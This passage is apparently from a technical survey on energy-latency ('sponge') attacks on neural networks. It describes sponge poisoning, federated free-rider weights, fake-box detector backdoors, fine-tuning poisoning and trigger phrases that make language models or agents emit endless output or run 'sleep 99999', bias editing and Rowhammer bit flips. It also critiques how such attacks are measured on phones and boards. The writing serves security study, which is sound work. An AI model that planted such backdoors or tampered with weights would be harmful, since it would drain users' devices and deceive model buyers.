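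The smooth count has zero slope at zero, so the energy term does not directly push a neuron that is switched off. Training can still affect that neuron through β, because a pattern detector uses the same β for its responses everywhere in the image and in every image. When training raises β because of responses that are barely positive, it raises the negative ones too.

Tampering with training can shift the thresholds in all the layers at once, whereas an attacker who can only choose the input has to work with fixed thresholds.

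### Is this really poisoned data?

In the sponge poisoning attack that Cinà and colleagues designed, the attacker doesn't alter any images or labels. The attacker chooses ordinary samples from the dataset and uses them only to decide which training steps get a different update rule.

Later descriptions often blur the difference between controlling the training data and controlling the training process. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe an adversary who "controls a fraction of the training data". *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), which applied the attack to phones, gives its attacker "control of a portion" of the dataset, although it uses the same training loop. "Poisoning" is still a fair name under the broad definition used by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, which includes tampering with the data, the learning process or the weights.

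Research on federated learning has clearer terms. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, in which a malicious participant corrupts its own training data, from model poisoning, in which it manipulates the update it sends. Model poisoning is stronger because the participant can send updates that ordinary training couldn't produce. Sponge poisoning is a form of model poisoning under this distinction.

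This attack can't happen if a developer trains on downloaded photographs with trustworthy code, because each training step follows only the error gradient, with no energy term. To get the same effect through data, an attacker would have to find pictures or labels that make ordinary training remove zeros. Cinà and colleagues left that problem to future work.

Downloading training code is riskier because the attack takes only a few extra lines, though someone who reads the code could spot them. A developer who downloads a finished model has the least protection, because the file contains only weights and no record of the training, and an accuracy test won't reveal the tampering.

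### Federated learning in a fleet of devices

In federated learning, the devices keep their data and share only what they have learned from it. A typical round works like this:

1. The server picks some of the devices at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each one trains the model on its own data for a few passes.
3. Each one sends back the change in the weights, called its update.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to devices with more data, and adds the result to the model.

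In federated learning, a malicious device could use sponge steps in its own training and return the result. After averaging, every device in the fleet would receive the altered model, including devices the attacker has never been near. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Cinà and colleagues call an attacker who controls only a few updates "a likely scenario" and give federated learning as an example.

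The experiments don't show that the attack works in federated learning. They simulated the limited attacker within a single training run, by applying sponge steps to 5 to 15% of the samples. In such a run, each sponge step takes full effect, and the next step starts from the altered weights. In federated learning, by contrast, the server first averages the malicious update with the others. If one of ten devices with equal amounts of data raises β by 0.5 and the others leave it unchanged, the shared model's β rises by only 0.05. The change might build up over many rounds if honest training leaves it in place, but this needs to be tested.

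An attacker could multiply the update by ten to make up for the averaging. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that such scaling can noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, so it is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also object to how much of the fleet researchers typically let the attacker control, and consider 1 to 10% realistic. Many published attacks need 20 to 50% of the devices, or assume that the same malicious devices take part in every round. But breaking into devices is expensive, and the server chooses devices at random. If the server picks 10 of 100 devices per round, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four in a given round.

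Sponge poisoning may be less demanding, since a 5% share was enough in the single training run. An attacker with 5 of the 100 devices would supply 5% of the updates on average, but at irregular intervals. In about 58% of rounds, the server would pick none of the five, and only honest devices would update the model.

Attackers also have easier ways to gain a share of the participants than breaking into other people's devices. *XFED* (2026) notes that coordinating many hijacked devices requires reliable communication among them, often through a botnet, and describes an alternative in which the attacker registers fake participants. These can run on any computer, so they avoid the problem of a small device being too slow to finish the extra calculations before the round ends. A server that verifies its participants can block many of the fake ones, but an attacker could still buy a few genuine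 cameras and tamper with those.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested six attacks under realistic conditions. The attacks plant backdoors, which are hidden triggers for wrong answers. The team simulated 100 participants with uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections. Several attacks that had worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became erratic, and some visibly damaged the model's accuracy, but several still succeeded on image and text tasks. The team tested no energy attacks, and a backdoor may be easier or harder to keep in a shared model than a general loss of zeros.

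All 14 available platforms that the study lists offer plain averaging, and 11 have no built-in defence against poisoning. The other three include methods such as Krum, which favours updates that are close to their neighbours. Even these methods can fail. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* explains that an attacker can craft an update that looks ordinary in its individual values, its direction and its distance from the others.

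Some evidence suggests that crafted updates do more harm than altered data. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) simulated a mobile network in which 3 of 20 participants were malicious. Two kinds of crafted update cut the network's energy efficiency by 29% and 80%, and both did more damage than changing about 5% of the training data. However, the energy was wasted by the model's bad decisions in controlling the radio network, and the study does not cover the energy the model itself uses.

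### A federated energy attack on real boards

The most direct test is EvoWeight, a 2025 attack that Akram and other colleagues of Meyers helped develop. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) describes the attack. It ran on the PYNQ-Z2, a small board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture. The network sorted heartbeats into five types, and each weight was either 0 or 1.

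The attacker is a "free-rider" that trains honestly for the first few rounds, then stops training and submits crafted weights. When the server sends back the averaged model, the free-rider discards it and keeps its last clean copy, so only the honest participants use the extra energy.

The attacker changes some of the zeros in the network's weights to ones and uses an evolutionary search to select the changes that keep accuracy above 80%. The search is similar to the one that produced sponge examples and requires no gradients or training data. The best version changed 1,122 of the network's 16,711 zeros.

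A one-bit network replaces multiplication with a check of whether two bits match, then counts the matches. More matches make more transistors switch in the counting circuits, which raises the activity term in the energy equation from the first section. Unlike Cinà and colleagues' attack, this mechanism doesn't depend on a chip that skips zeros.

Meyers and colleagues measured the power of the whole board with a resistor in its supply line. With the crafted weights installed directly, average power rose by 16% and peak power by 17.4%. Each inference also took 2.3% longer, so its energy rose by about 19%. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point from 81.65%. The energy increase is large for so few changed bits, though Meyers notes that power on such boards is hard to measure precisely when the chip is lightly loaded.

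The effect was less consistent after averaging. With two participants, one of them malicious, the honest participant's peak power rose by up to about 15% during ten rounds of federated learning that included further training on both the server and the devices. The increase shrank in later rounds, and most of the values labelled on the thesis's chart are below 5%. Meyers attributes the decline to the malicious participant, a free-rider, which kept submitting the same weights while the shared model changed. Crafting new weights each round might sustain the effect, but it would take the attacker more work.

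To protect privacy, the system also added random noise to the updates and combined them so that the server couldn't tell which participant had sent which update. Both measures make tampering harder to detect. In a fleet with the same protections, an operator who noticed a rise in power use would have trouble tracing it to a device.

The other tests had five participants, one to four of them malicious, so the attacker held 20% to 80% of the fleet. That is far more than the 1% to 10% that Chen, Zhao and colleagues consider realistic. In a fleet of thousands of cameras, averaging would dilute a single free-rider's weights much more. The training service from the start of this section avoids this dilution because it controls every step and delivers the finished model itself.

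## Can poisoned data, hidden triggers or edited weights do the same?

Sponge poisoning requires control of the training procedure, but attackers with other kinds of access can also target some models. Someone who can only alter training samples can make an object detector slower or a language model write far longer answers. Someone who obtains a finished model can raise its energy use by editing its weights. Most of these attacks raise energy use less than sponge poisoning does, and several studies measured only time or output length.

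### Fake boxes in a detector's training data

A classifier's training data consists of pictures and labels, which don't specify how many activations should be zero. But the boxes a detector should draw on each picture are listed in its training data, so anyone who can edit the list can train the detector to draw more.

*Event Burst Trigger* (2026) describes such an attack on a spiking detector for event cameras:

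1. Choose some of the training samples at random.
2. Add trigger events to each one, either as a patch in the background beside a real object or as noise across several consecutive frames.
3. Add many fake boxes to the sample's labels, and keep all the real ones.
4. Leave the victim to train the detector as usual.

The detector learns to associate the trigger with a dense crowd of objects. When the trigger appears later, the detector produces many more candidate boxes for the next steps to sort through. The patch sits beside the real object instead of covering it, so the detector still learns to find real objects.

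The attacker doesn't need the training code or the finished model, but must be able to change the training samples and their labels, and later put the trigger in front of the sensor. Anyone who looked through the altered samples would probably notice clusters of boxes with no objects in them.

Xiao and colleagues developed a "sponge backdoor" for ordinary detectors in 2024. According to Gu and colleagues, it poisons training so that NMS takes longer on pictures with a trigger, while accuracy on clean pictures stays the same. The reported effect is on time, not energy. As with Overload, extra time drains the battery most in a device that would otherwise go back to sleep.

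Some attacks with the same aim need more than altered data. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes a backdoor that requires control of the training code, because it adds three terms to the error that training minimises. One makes more regions of the picture count as objects, another raises their confidence so that they pass the detector's filter, and the third concerns the area of the bounding boxes.

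### One long answer in the fine-tuning data

A language model also learns from examples how long its answers should be. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) began by asking seven models for very long answers, such as "Hello" repeated 16,000 times, but the answers averaged under 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that a model rarely writes more than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data, the examples used in a shorter second round of training.

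To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on ten samples through the company's service. Nine samples were ordinary, and the tenth had a repetitive answer that ran to the model's limit of 16,384 tokens. The fine-tuning cost less than a dollar. When asked to repeat something, the poisoned model wrote up to the limit in all 100 tests. A copy fine-tuned on ten ordinary samples wrote 489 tokens on average, so the poisoned sample made the answers about 34 times as long. On other questions, the quality and length of the answers hardly changed.

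The poisoned model repeated the right word but ignored how many times the user had asked for it, so even a harmless request for a few repetitions might trigger a long output. Other kinds of long training sample worked less well. When given the same instruction again, the model wrote about 1,433 tokens after fine-tuning on one long article and only 157 after fine-tuning on a long piece of code.

This attacker controls only the data, but controls the whole fine-tuning set, and one sample in ten is a large share. The experiment doesn't show that a single bad sample would work among thousands contributed by other people. Gao and colleagues mainly measured output length and expect energy and response time to grow roughly in proportion to it. The factor of 34 depends on the output limit, and would have been about 4 if the operator had capped answers at 2,048 tokens.

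A hidden trigger makes the attack more flexible, but in the study this version also required control of the fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues poisoned 1% of the samples for four open models and used the phrase "in 2025 year" as the trigger. Leaving out the end-of-answer token had little effect on three of the models, but also replacing the answers with a short repeating or counting pattern made outputs much longer. With the trigger, LLaMA-2-7B then wrote 3,900 to 4,500 tokens instead of 135.

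The strongest version changed the training rule for the poisoned samples to minimise

(usual error) + λ × (average logarithm of the end token's probability)

Training minimizes the logarithm of the end token's probability, which makes that token unlikely at every position. After this training, LLaMA-2-7B generated text until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens whenever the trigger appeared.

Gao and colleagues also attacked agents, which are language models that can run programs. They trained some agents to respond to the trigger with an endless loop, and others with the command "sleep 99999", which makes the computer wait for almost 28 hours. Both responses block the agent, and the attacks succeeded in at least 90% of tests. The loop would drain a battery much faster, because it keeps the processor busy while the sleep command leaves it almost idle.

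These triggers are phrases, but a trigger can also be visual. Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a vision-language model for driving produce abnormally long responses when a certain reflection appears in the picture. If a small device sends its pictures or its user's words to a server, most of the extra computation would happen there.

### Early exits that the network never takes

Huang and colleagues applied sponge poisoning to early-exit networks in 2024. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack stops the network from exiting early and makes each layer use more energy.

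These two effects multiply. In the earlier example of a camera with three exits, sending every picture to the last one multiplied the average work by 2.9. If the camera's chip also skips zeros and its network has a clean energy ratio of 0.749, removing every zero would multiply the energy by up to another 1.34, for a total of about 3.9 times. This is the upper limit for a hypothetical network, but it shows why a poisoned early-exit network could use much more energy than a poisoned ordinary one.

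Huang and colleagues call their method "data poisoning", but the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lists it among the attacks that need full control of training. The survey lists EfficFrog, a 2023 attack that also prevents early exits, as needing only partial control.

Altering the training data might be enough in principle. If an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of robins and gives them random labels, an exit trained on them should learn to make low-confidence predictions whenever the trigger is present. By contrast, for the attacks that remove zeros from ordinary networks, the survey lists the attacker as having full control in every case.

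### A backdoor that raises energy use

A model that uses more energy on every input may attract attention. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues tried to avoid this by confining the increase to pictures with a trigger (*Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). The trigger is a ramp, a smooth change in brightness across the picture. The ramp is 60 levels high on a scale of 255, and the attacker adds it at half strength. The attacker controls the whole training process and puts the trigger on fewer than 5% of the pictures.

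Training then maximises

(energy on triggered pictures) − λ₁ × (error on clean and triggered pictures) − λ₂ × (energy on clean pictures)

Energy here is the smooth count of nonzero activations that Cinà and colleagues used. The last term is new, and is meant to keep energy use normal when the trigger is absent. Because the network has trouble meeting all these goals at once, the researchers split the training into two phases:

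1. Give the triggered pictures an extra label of their own, so that a network with ten labels now has eleven. To use the new label correctly, the network has to learn to tell triggered pictures from clean ones. Meanwhile, the energy terms push it to produce more nonzero activations on the triggered ones.
2. Remove the extra label, give the triggered pictures their true labels back, and continue training until the network classifies them well. The energy terms stay in place, to keep energy use high on triggered pictures and normal on clean ones.

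The table shows the results. The energy ratios are estimates for a chip that skips zeros.

| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy ratio, ordinary model | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.814 | 0.807 |
| Energy ratio, backdoored model, clean pictures | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.820 | 0.823 |
| Energy ratio, backdoored model, triggered pictures | 0.873 | 0.890 | 0.831 | 0.832 |
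| Accuracy, ordinary model | 94.5% | 72.9% | 94.4% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy, backdoored model, clean pictures | 94.4% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy, backdoored model, triggered pictures | 92.6% | 66.1% | 92.0% | 60.7% |

The backdoor has a very small effect. The backdoored model uses 0.8 to 3.1% more energy on triggered pictures than an ordinary model does. On the backdoored model, triggered pictures take 1.1 to 1.4% more energy than clean ones.

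The training fully restored normal energy use on clean pictures in only one of the four cases, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the other three, the backdoored model used 0.7 to 2.0% more energy than an ordinary one without the trigger. For MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet, nearly two-thirds of the total increase occurred on clean pictures. That model also lost 12 percentage points of accuracy when the trigger was present.

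Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that fairly small networks lack the capacity for so many competing goals. Another likely reason is that the network applies the same thresholds to every picture. Sponge poisoning can lower them all, but a backdoor must not change how the network handles clean pictures, so it can only use pattern detectors that respond differently to the ramp.

An attacker who can choose the pictures may not need a backdoor. The nearly plain images described earlier raised the energy use of an untampered ResNet-18 by more than the backdoor did. The backdoor was more effective on MobileNetV2, and the backdoor's pictures look much more natural.

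### Editing a finished model

*The SkipSponge attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes an attack that requires no training. It raises the energy use of a finished model by changing its biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. One of these is the β in batch normalisation, and raising it removes zeros in the same way as sponge poisoning.

The attacker needs the model's structure and weights, a few sample pictures, and a way to estimate energy and check accuracy. A dishonest training service would have all of these, and so would an employee with access to the weights, or someone who downloads a popular model and uploads an altered copy. The attack then proceeds as follows:

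1. Find the ReLU layers and the layer just before each one.
2. Run the sample pictures through the model and record the responses that each bias affects. Calculate their mean and standard deviation, a measure of their spread.
3. Start with the first layer, and within it with the bias whose responses are most negative on average.
4. Raise that bias by half a standard deviation, then measure energy and accuracy again.
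5. If the energy has fallen, or accuracy has dropped by more than the attacker allows, undo the last change and go to the next bias. Otherwise raise the same bias again, up to two standard deviations in total.

Suppose a detector's responses follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 2% of them are positive. Each step raises the mean by 0.25. About 7% of responses are positive after one step, 16% after two, and half after four, when the mean reaches zero. The attacker stops earlier if the model's answers get too much worse.

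Most of the energy increase comes from the first few layers, which have the most activations. Changing these layers usually lowers accuracy to the attacker's limit, so the attacker can change little in later layers.

te Lintelo and colleagues compared SkipSponge with sponge poisoning in the accelerator simulator that the earlier studies used. The table shows a selection of their results.

| Model and data | Accuracy before | SkipSponge: accuracy | SkipSponge: energy | Sponge poisoning: accuracy | Sponge poisoning: energy |
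|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, handwritten digits | 99% | 94% | +11.8% | 97% | +8.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 89% | +4.0% | 86% | +32.6% |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 88% | 83% | +6.5% | 74% | +25.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 87% | +3.0% | 91% | +22.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 57% | 52% | +1.4% | 54% | +24.8% |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | – | 95 | +13.1% | 93 | +4.4% |
| StarGAN, ageing of faces | – | 95 | +4.8% | 84 | +1.5% |

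The last two models in the table produce pictures instead of labels. StarGAN alters photographs of faces, and the autoencoder compresses its input and rebuilds it. For these two, the table shows how similar their pictures are to an untampered model's, where 100 means identical.

Across tests, SkipSponge raised energy use by 1.4 to 13.1%, compared with 0.1 to 38.6% for sponge poisoning. The 13.1% increase was on the autoencoder, which processed images of digits, but engineers also use autoencoders to spot unusual sensor readings, so the result could matter for small devices. On colour-image classifiers, SkipSponge raised energy use by at most 6.5%, and sponge poisoning raised it several times as much.

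The comparison is somewhat unfair to sponge poisoning because te Lintelo and colleagues used the same λ and σ for every model, whereas Cinà and colleagues tuned them for each model and lost little accuracy. When both attacks were allowed to lose one percentage point of accuracy on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, SkipSponge raised energy by 2.1% and sponge poisoning by 22.6%.

The main advantage of SkipSponge is that it needs very little data. With 500 pictures, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, it raised VGG-16's energy use by 4.0%. With only five pictures, the increase was still 3.3%, though accuracy fell by three points instead of two.

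SkipSponge also leaves fewer traces inside the model than sponge poisoning does. On VGG-16, sponge poisoning raised the percentage of positive activations in every layer by 10 to 50%, and to more than 99% in some places. SkipSponge left some layers unchanged and raised others by only a few percentage points. The biases also stayed closer to their original values. A buyer who tests only accuracy might still notice SkipSponge first, because it lowered most of the classifiers' accuracy by five percentage points.

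To compare the pictures, the researchers showed 47 people an image from an untampered StarGAN beside one from each attacked version. In 87% of the answers, people found the SkipSponge image closer to the original. A second group of 16 people with a background in computer science gave almost the same result. This shows that SkipSponge changes the pictures less than sponge poisoning does, but neither group was asked whether an image came from a tampered model.

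SkipSponge works only if the model produces zeros that the attack can remove. When te Lintelo and colleagues replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which turns negative sums into small negative numbers instead of zeros, energy use rose close to its maximum without any attack. They also point out that the zero-skipping accelerators cited in the earlier sponge studies exist only as simulated designs. The percentages for SkipSponge, like the energy backdoor's results, are therefore predictions for a type of chip rather than measurements from a device.

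### Weights that change after delivery

A buyer can inspect a model on arrival, but its weights may change later. EvoWeight, the federated attack on FPGA boards described in the previous section, spreads its edited weights through normal model updates, which the honest participants install themselves. *EvoWeight sponge poisoning of FPGA based DNN accelerators* (2025) reports that the board drew more power and processed 4.75% fewer inputs in a given time.

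EvoWeight changed more than a thousand one-bit weights. An attacker who can alter individual bits in a device's memory may need far fewer changes, because some bits affect a number's value much more than others. In a common 8-bit format, the number 3 is 00000011. Flipping the last bit changes it to 2, but flipping the first changes it to −125.

One way to flip bits is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. Gu and colleagues describe a Rowhammer attack on an object detector. It changed 31 bits in parameters that affect NMS, and raised latency by up to 71.6 milliseconds, or 20.4 times. The reported result was measured on real hardware, but it covers latency and not energy.

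BitHydra, an attack on language models, needs even fewer changes. Gu and colleagues report that flipping one to four bits was enough to suppress the token that ends a response in ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights. The altered model then keeps writing until it reaches an externally set limit, whatever the user asks.

Such an attacker needs physical access to the device or a program running on the same machine. Rowhammer also works only on DRAM, which many microcontrollers don't use. Someone who can run programs on a battery-powered device could drain it more simply by keeping the processor busy. A flipped bit is harder to find, though, because the change can be made only in working memory, leaving the stored model file intact. In that case, it disappears when the device reloads the model.

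### The routes compared

In the table, "simulated" means an estimate for a chip that skips zeros. The last column lists what a buyer could see without knowing which attack to look for.

| Route | Access needed | When the effect appears | Energy increase | What a buyer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake boxes in detector data | Training samples and their labels | When the trigger is present | Reported as extra boxes or time | Odd labels, if the buyer has the training data |
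| Long answer in fine-tuning data | The fine-tuning samples | On requests to repeat something | Output about 34 times as long | Endless answers to such requests |
| Poisoned early-exit network | The training process | On every input | Fewer early exits and more work per layer | Few ordinary pictures leaving early |
| Sponge poisoning | The training process | On every input | 0.1 to 57%, simulated | Few zeros in any layer, and sometimes lower accuracy |
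| Energy backdoor | The training process | Mainly with the trigger, but often slightly without it | 0.8 to 3.1%, simulated | Accuracy 3 to 5 points lower on Tiny ImageNet |
| SkipSponge | The finished weights and a few pictures | On every input | 1.4 to 13.1%, simulated | Accuracy 2 to 5 points lower on classifiers |
| EvoWeight | A place in federated learning | On every input after an update | About 19% per inference with the weights installed directly, measured on a board | Higher power use after an update, and accuracy about 1 point lower |
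| Bit flips | Physical access, or a program on the same machine | On every input after the flip | Reported as time (up to 20.4 times) or output length | Nothing in the delivered file |

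## What has been measured on real devices?

Most energy figures for attacks that reduce the number of zeros in a model's calculations come from a simulator, including the 57% increase from sponge poisoning. Researchers later tested sponge poisoning on four phones and reported up to about 30% more battery use, but their measurements conflict. The largest increases on real hardware come from attacks that add computation, such as making a translation model produce far too much text.

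### What each instrument can show

| Instrument | What it gives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | The number of multiplications, spikes, tokens or boxes | Memory traffic, idle power, and whether the hardware really skips anything |
| Accelerator simulator | Estimated joules for a chip design | Whether a real chip behaves that way |
| Processor or graphics-card counter | The energy of one component in a real computer | The rest of the device, and very short events |
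| Software estimator | An approximate energy figure for a program | Rapid changes, and the effects of heat |
| Power meter or shunt resistor | The energy entering the whole device | Which component used it |

Counts, such as output length or number of operations, are easy to reproduce but can be a poor guide to energy. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made a code-writing model's output 3 to 10 times as long but raised energy use by only 49%. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also relied on a count for their estimate for spiking networks on Loihi, multiplying the number of operations by a fixed energy per operation.

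Shumailov and colleagues' simulator works similarly for ordinary networks. It counts the multiplications and memory accesses in one inference and assigns each a fixed amount of energy, using published figures for a chip with 45-nanometre transistors running at 0.9 volts. One fetch from external memory uses as much energy as 527 multiplications, so the result depends heavily on how much data is assumed to leave the chip. A small chip that keeps its activations in its own memory would save much less energy by skipping a zero.

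The researchers ran the same text attacks through the simulator and a graphics card, which allows a rough check of the simulator. For translation into German with the 2016 data, energy use rose by a factor of 31 in the simulator and 28 on the card. For the 50-character pronoun task, it rose by a factor of 14 in the simulator and 27 on the card. But these attacks work mainly by adding tokens, so the comparison barely tests how well the simulator handles zeros.

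*SCALE-Sim v3* (2025) describes a better-tested simulator. Its developers compared its energy estimates with detailed chip-layout calculations for two accelerators and found differences of 4.6% and 4.8%. These differences exceed the 2 to 4% increase from a sponge image, although an error that affects the sponge image and the normal image equally cancels out in their ratio.

Counters come closer to a real measurement. RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) reports the energy of an Intel processor, and NVML (NVIDIA Management Library) does the same for a graphics card. Shumailov and colleagues cite tests that found both fairly accurate, as long as a program doesn't read them too often. *DRAINCODE* (2026), the paper on the code-writing attack, warns that NVML leaves out the processor and the rest of the system, so its figures may be too low. Energy and time also differed by up to a factor of 10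 between two similarly configured servers in some of Shumailov and colleagues' black-box tests.

Software estimators such as CodeCarbon, a Python package, infer energy use from other signals. CodeCarbon reads hardware counters where it can and otherwise estimates power from the processor's specifications. Estimates based on specifications can't detect a processor drawing more power over the same running time, which an attack that reduces the number of zeros in a model's computations might cause.

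A meter in the supply line avoids that problem. The EvoWeight researchers measured their FPGA board with a shunt resistor, a small resistor whose voltage shows how much current is flowing. Phones are harder to measure this way. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) notes that fitting an external power monitor means modifying the phone, which changes how it heats up.

### Which chips skip zeros?

The attack studies do not establish which common IoT chips and software libraries skip zero activations. Shumailov and colleagues say that real chips now use this technique, but the SkipSponge researchers point out that the accelerators cited in the earlier sponge studies are only simulated designs.

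Many chips that advertise support for sparsity skip zero weights, which are fixed once the model is finished, rather than zero activations, which change with every input. Müller and Quiring cite Nvidia's A100, which speeds up calculations if two out of every four weights are zero. The phone study *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites Samsung's Exynos 9820, a phone chip that performs 3.6 trillion operations per second per watt on a network with no zero weights and 11.5 trillion when 75% of the weights are zero.

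Ordinary sponge poisoning targets activations and needn't change the number of zero weights, so it may not affect the energy that zero weights save. An attacker might remove that saving by replacing the zero weights with tiny nonzero ones. Based on the Exynos figures, this could multiply energy use by up to 3.2, more than any increase reported for removing zero activations. That estimate is only inferred from the chip's efficiency, and the phone study didn't test it.

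A microcontroller without an accelerator runs its network on an ordinary processor core. Unless the software checks for zeros, the core performs every multiplication, so removing zeros should have little effect on energy use. The values can still affect power slightly, because different numbers make different transistors switch. *AdvScan* (2026) found that inputs designed to cause wrong answers produced unusual power traces in one layer of a small network. But its score compares each trace with a normal template, so it doesn't show that the tampered inputs used more energy.

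Quantisation can also weaken the attack. Suppose a layer's activations range from 0 to 6 and the device stores them in 8 bits. The smallest step is then 6/255, or about 0.024, so an activation of 0.01 rounds to zero. The attacker has to push activations higher to keep them nonzero, which may make it harder to preserve the model's answers.

An engineer can test a product by running a normal model and a sponge-poisoned copy on the same pictures and comparing the power they use. If the difference is negligible even though the poisoned copy has very few zeros left, the device probably doesn't skip zeros.

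### Wang and colleagues' phone tests

Wang and colleagues tested sponge poisoning on two phones, one with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip and one with an older Snapdragon 845. They trained two compact networks, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, on CIFAR-10, applying sponge steps to 25% of the training data. An app then ran the test images through each model repeatedly for roughly 30 to 40 minutes. The phones were in flight mode with the screen at its dimmest, and each test started with a full battery.

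Android doesn't let third-party apps measure their own energy use precisely, so the researchers relied on indirect readings. Google's Battery Historian tool divides each component's estimated energy use among the apps that use it. If the processor uses 100 milliamp-hours in 20 minutes and an app uses it for 10 of those minutes, the tool attributes 50 milliamp-hours to the app, whatever it was doing. The researchers acknowledge that such estimates often contain considerable errors. They also recorded the fall in battery level, and read the battery's current and voltage after every 100 pictures.

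The table compares the last two methods. We calculated the final column from the published averages, as current × voltage × time over the whole run.

| Chip and network | Attack strength (λ) | Battery used, clean → poisoned | Change in calculated energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 1 | 16% → 17% | +0.5% |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 10 | 16% → 20% | −4.4% |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 20 | 16% → 21% | +2.3% |
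| 845, MobileNetV3 | 1 | 16% → 18% | +0.2% |
| 845, MobileNetV3 | 10 | 16% → 19% | +0.9% |
| 845, MobileNetV3 | 20 | 16% → 18% | 0.0% |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 | 10 | 16% → 20% | −0.4% |
| 845, MobileNetV2 | 10 | 14% → 16% | +0.2% |

The strongest attack on the newer phone raised consumption by nearly a third when measured by battery level, but by about 2% when measured by current and voltage. A slightly weaker attack lowered energy use by the second measure. The results also differ for the clean MobileNetV3 run on that phone, which used 16% of the battery's charge according to battery level, while the current readings imply about 23% of its rated charge.

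Part of the confusion comes from the difference between power and energy. After the first ten passes through the pictures, the model with λ = 20 drew 12% more power than the clean one but finished 9% sooner. The researchers also report Battery Historian's discharge rate, which measures how fast the battery drains, so it rises even if the total energy for the task hardly changes. The tool gives this rate in coarse steps, such as 36, 40, 45 and 52% per hour.

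Wang and colleagues conclude that newer chips with better AI accelerators are more vulnerable. The battery levels fit that conclusion, but the current readings don't. The tables also give only one figure for each model, without showing how much it would vary across repeated tests. The study therefore doesn't establish that sponge poisoning drains a phone faster or that either chip skips zero activations.

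### A second phone study

In *Poster*, Paul and Kourtellis (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about which phones are at risk. They tested ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 on a Samsung S20 and a much older Nexus 5. In their scenario, a malicious app with full control of the phone replaces another app's model or makes that app train a poisoned one.

The researchers trained clean and poisoned models on a server, converted them to a quantised format for phones, and ran at least 2,000 CIFAR-10 images through each. They repeated every test 20 times with a full battery and the display off. On average, the poisoned models took 13% longer and drained the battery 15% faster. Processor and memory use hardly changed. The effect was small for MobileNetV2 on the Samsung but pronounced on the Nexus.

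Most of the extra drain could come from the longer running time, because at constant power a run that takes 13% longer uses 13% more energy. The poster doesn't explain why the models ran more slowly or identify a zero-skipping chip in either phone.

The repeated tests make this study stronger than Wang and colleagues' in one respect, but the runs may have been too short for a battery gauge to measure reliably. Wang and colleagues' clean model used about 15% of a battery on 100,000 pictures, so at that rate 2,000 pictures would use about 0.3%. Paul and Kourtellis also took their battery figures from Battery Historian. *EnerInfer* (2026) notes that commercial devices usually cannot measure the power of a single component.

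An attacker who can replace the model could drain the battery more simply by running any demanding program, as could the bit-flipping attacker. But replacing the model is harder to notice because processor use stays normal.

### Longer outputs on phones, and tests on other boards

The evidence is stronger when an attack makes the model run more steps. NMTSloth, a 2022 attack on translation models, changes as little as one character of the input so that the model delays the token that ends its output. Gu and colleagues report that it raised the energy use of a computer's processor by 86 to 3,052%. On a mobile device, they report, its inputs drained more than 30 times as much battery as normal ones, a difference large enough that even a crude battery gauge would show it.

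The size of the increase depends on the operator's settings. NMTSloth found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical sentence needs. A lower limit would have made the increase smaller.

Such attacks could do more harm to phones that run their own chatbots, because ordinary use already drains the battery quickly. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that 20 typical conversations used 6 to 25% of a phone's battery in under 15 minutes. If an attack multiplied the energy of each conversation by 10, 8 to 33 conversations would empty a full battery.

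Researchers have mostly measured time rather than energy on Nvidia's Jetson boards. Chen and colleagues slowed an object detector about tenfold on a Jetson NX but gave no energy figure. *Can't Slow me Down* compared two Jetson boards, with 384 and 1,024 graphics cores, and found that the work in NMS grew steeply with the number of boxes on both. It suggests that edge devices need more cores to tolerate such attacks, but more cores may also draw more power. The main energy result on a Jetson is EREBA's, which covers only the graphics processor.

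No one appears to have published a measured sponge attack on a microcontroller, the kind of chip in the plant-disease camera. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) does cover wearable sensors, and explores pruning as a defence for them. A researcher could test microcontrollers with existing equipment and methods by adding poisoned models to MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark that measures the time and energy microcontrollers use on tasks such as image classification and speech recognition.

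### From the network to the battery

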